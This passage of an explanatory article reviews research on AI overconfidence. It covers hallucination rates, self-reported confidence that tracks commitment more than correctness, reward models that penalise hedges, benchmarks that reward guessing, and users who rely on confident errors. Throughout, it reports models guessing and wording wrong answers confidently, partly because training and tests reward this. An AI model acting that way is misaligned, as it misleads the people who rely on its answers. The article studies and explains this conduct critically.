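Other models guess far more, though the rate can fall quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. Both rates predate the revised test, so they are not directly comparable with the Gemini figures. By November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), but accuracy does not measure how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. The hallucination rates also do not show how the models worded their wrong answers.

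When an AI declines to answer some questions, that also affects whether people accept the answers it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. Some participants received advice on every decision, while others received none on a randomly chosen subset and knew that the adviser was selective. Selective advice raised acceptance among people who considered themselves financially knowledgeable and tended to lower it among those who did not. The advice was always sound, so the experiment did not test whether the first group would also have accepted more planted errors.

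### Scores that models give their own answers

A developer could ask a model that seldom hedges for a confidence score and turn the score into a hedge. This works only if the score is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that such scores separate the two poorly. He had four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. In a later step, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to reply "I don't know".

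The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.68. The probabilities they assigned to the answer options did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right; for numeric scores, the AUC was typically 0.20 higher. A user who reads "95% sure" therefore learns more about whether the model would stick to its answer than about whether the answer is true.

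In an extreme case, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on one set of questions, though all four models got less than half of that set right. The uncertainty scores in Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better, but they covered only eight answers.

Part of the overconfidence comes from the model treating an answer as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six open-weight models' confidence in the same answer when it appeared as the model's earlier reply and when it appeared as something the user had written. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

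The finding suggests a simple remedy of pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. This lowered the expected calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average. But confidence in right and wrong answers still overlapped heavily, so a developer who uses this method to decide which answers to hedge would have to test whether those answers are mostly wrong.

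### Hedging in nine models of 2023

Models already seldom hedged three years earlier. Before building the Marvin game, Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023, all versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 or Claude. They asked each model 284 four-option exam questions using each of 49 prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries.

| Type of prompt | Answers with any hedge or strengthener (%) |
|---|---|
| Question only | about 5 |
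| Request to reason step by step | 16 |
| Request to express certainty | 65 |

Across the prompts that asked for more than an answer, 20% of responses contained a strengthener, such as "I'm confident", and 14% contained a hedge. Answers with a strengthener were wrong 47% of the time, and answers with a hedge 68% of the time. Random guessing on four-option questions would be wrong 75% of the time, so both kinds of wording carried some information, but a strengthener was a poor reason to believe an answer.

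Most of these answers came from prompts that required some statement of certainty, so the 47% does not describe what users saw in 2023. In ordinary use, the models gave the answer without one. The hedging rate in the 2026 study is higher than 5%, but the difference does not show that models have become more likely to express uncertainty, because a model that only has to pick a letter has little reason to write "I think".

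### A reward model that penalises hedges

Zhou and colleagues trace the shortage of hedges to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores responses accordingly. Developers then train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring responses. If raters dislike hedges even slightly, the chatbot may learn to avoid them whether or not its answer is right.

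The researchers first compared three versions of GPT-3 from different stages of training. One had learned only from general text, another had also learned from examples of good responses, and the last had gone through RLHF. When prompted to express certainty, the first two used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF version used more strengtheners than hedges. The LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal, but their developers had applied RLHF together with training on example responses, so the reversal can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

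Next they tested a publicly available reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's".

| Opening | Average reward score |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | 0.82 |
| Hedge | −1.86 |

Training on these scores would mainly push a chatbot towards plain statements, which fits the 5% figure for ordinary questions. It would also explain why the models used strengtheners more than hedges when a prompt required one or the other, since a strengthener lowers the reward less than a hedge does.

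The human choices behind such scores were much less lopsided, and they showed a mild dislike of hedges but no preference for overclaiming. In the rating datasets used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They also slightly preferred plain texts to ones with strengtheners.

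Raters may have rejected some of the hedged texts for their poor content rather than for the hedge, since the researchers' own figures show that hedged answers are wrong more often. The test of the reward model avoids this problem because the openings contained no answer to judge. But that model was trained on complete responses, so its scores for fragments may exaggerate how much it penalizes a hedge within a good answer.

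### Later findings on the cause, and remedies

More recent studies agree that training after the first stage makes models overconfident, but they differ on how. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six models with and without this later training. The training raised their accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but also their calibration error by 13.1 points. Using the chat format added another 2.7 points to the error. The paper compared only the starting and finished versions, so its results cannot show whether RLHF or an earlier step increased the error.

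Their review of other research lists three explanations. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often score confident responses higher, whether or not they are correct, which supports the account by Zhou and colleagues most directly. Xiao and colleagues (2025) blame "preference collapse", in which a model trained to please raters stops giving weight to alternative answers that might be right. Zhu and colleagues (2023) point to training on example responses and to the use of machine-written examples. All three could be partly true. However, they concern confidence scores and probabilities as well as wording, and a model can become better calibrated internally without hedging more often.

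Tests of AI models may add to the problem. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most tests encourage guessing because they count only correct answers. Suppose a model has a probability p of guessing right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess is worth p points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero, so guessing always pays. If each wrong answer also costs one point, a guess is worth

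p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and pays only when p is above 50%. A penalty of three points would raise that threshold to 75%. Artificial Analysis deducts points for wrong answers for this reason. The five models' habit of answering questions with missing details fits this argument, but it fits the reward-model account equally well.

The proposed remedies target the suspected causes. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more hedged examples to the rating data and making raters aware of their bias. They also consider swapping the raters' choices in some comparisons, but warn that this could introduce new biases. Leng and colleagues corrected the reward model instead, and Xiao and colleagues retrained the finished model with calibration as a goal. Luo and colleagues (2025) used the model's confidence before the later training, which is usually better calibrated, to guide the finished model's confidence.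 All of these methods require access to the training process, whereas anyone who uses a model can present its answer as the user's own.

The low hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models show that developers can greatly reduce guessing, although it is unclear from the published scores how they did it. A comparable improvement in hedging would have to appear in ordinary answers, where nobody has asked the model how sure it is.

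### Confident errors across languages

The harm from a confident error depends on how often models produce one and how often people believe it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, multiply the two:

overreliance risk = share of confident answers that are wrong × share of confident answers that people rely on

To get the first number, they gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Examples in the prompt showed the models how to include an expression of certainty or doubt, and people who knew each language well rated how certain GPT-4o's expressions sounded. For the second number, they recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw trivia questions, half in English and half in the other language, followed by only the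 opening of a reply, as in the first Marvin experiment.

| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that were wrong (%) | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Confident openings that people relied on (%) | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| Overreliance risk (%) | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 11.7 |

Of 100 English answers in which GPT-4o sounds certain, about 11 are wrong. If people rely on 66.3% of confident answers, they will accept between seven and eight of those 11 (7.5% in the table). In Japanese, 15 of the 100 would be wrong and people would accept about 12. Averaged over the four languages, the share of confident answers that are wrong but accepted is nearly 10% for GPT-4o and about 40% for the smaller of the Llama models, which makes far more mistakes.

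GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions signalled doubt. This may protect Japanese speakers less than the figure suggests, because hedging is more common in Japanese generally, and the same bilingual participants relied more on hedged openings in Japanese than in English. A developer who measured the effect of "I think" on English speakers and then translated the phrase into Japanese would overestimate how much caution it produces in Japanese speakers.

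The formula leaves out how often a model sounds certain. In English, 42% of GPT-4o's expressions were confident, so 100 answers, confident or not, would lead to about 3.1 accepted confident errors (42 × 7.5%). In German, 53% were confident, which gives about 5.1. In Japanese, at most 41% were confident, which gives at most 4.8. By this count, German speakers may face the greatest risk of the three groups, because the model's answers to them are confident more often.

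The product also assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally, because participants never saw an answer. When people see answers, they catch some errors, as players did in the game with the overconfident Marvin.

The published 7.5% is probably too low for an ordinary chatbot, because models rarely express certainty unless a prompt asks for it. The usual risk comes from plain statements, and Rathi and colleagues note that people in earlier work relied on these even more than on expressions of certainty. GPT-4o got about 19% of the English questions wrong. If it stated every answer plainly and people relied on 66.3% of them, they would accept between 12 and 13 errors per 100 answers.

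### People who stop saying "I don't know"

A chatbot that always answers may also make its users less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention, so that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

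The table shows how often participants declined when a wrong answer cost them nothing.

| Experiment | How the AI's advice appeared | "I don't know" without AI (%) | "I don't know" with AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, written live | 36 | 6 |
| 1b | On request, written beforehand | 44 | 3 |
| 2 | On request, and participants rated their confidence | 17 | 1 |
| 3 | On request | 32 | 2 |
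| 4 | Automatically | 35 | 1 |

People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right, 9.2% compared with 27.5% without it over the last three experiments. Some of them must have given up a correct answer that they knew or would have guessed, because bad guesses on questions they would otherwise have skipped would not have reduced the number they got right. People with AI advice were also much more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 in the second experiment, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

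Money made people somewhat more careful. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything if they said "I don't know". With AI advice available, they said "I don't know" on 2% to 8% of questions. They also asked for the advice a little less often when they had the choice, and gave more correct answers than people with AI advice and no money at stake. At these rates, the average loss in the third experiment still works out to about 36 cents over the six questions with AI advice, compared with about 3 cents without it. A person who declined every time would have lost nothing.

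Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants were not delegating sensibly, because the chatbot was unreliable. But participants did not know that, and they had no feedback to correct their expectations. Someone who has found chatbots right on most questions has good reason to expect a better answer from one than from a vague memory of a film. The experiments show that people do not notice when a question falls outside what a chatbot can answer reliably, but not that they would stop declining if its advice were usually right and they knew its limits.

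The film questions were also unusually hard for Step 3.5 Flash, the model the researchers chose. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the other film questions correctly, but all three failed to name the vehicle that a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy. The car is a Toyota Aygo, but Step 3.5 Flash said it was a 2007 Fiat 500 and called it "a notable part of her character's practical and resourceful nature". The researchers did not vary the wording of the advice, so nobody knows how many participants would have written "I don't know" if that answer had begun with "I'm not sure, but".
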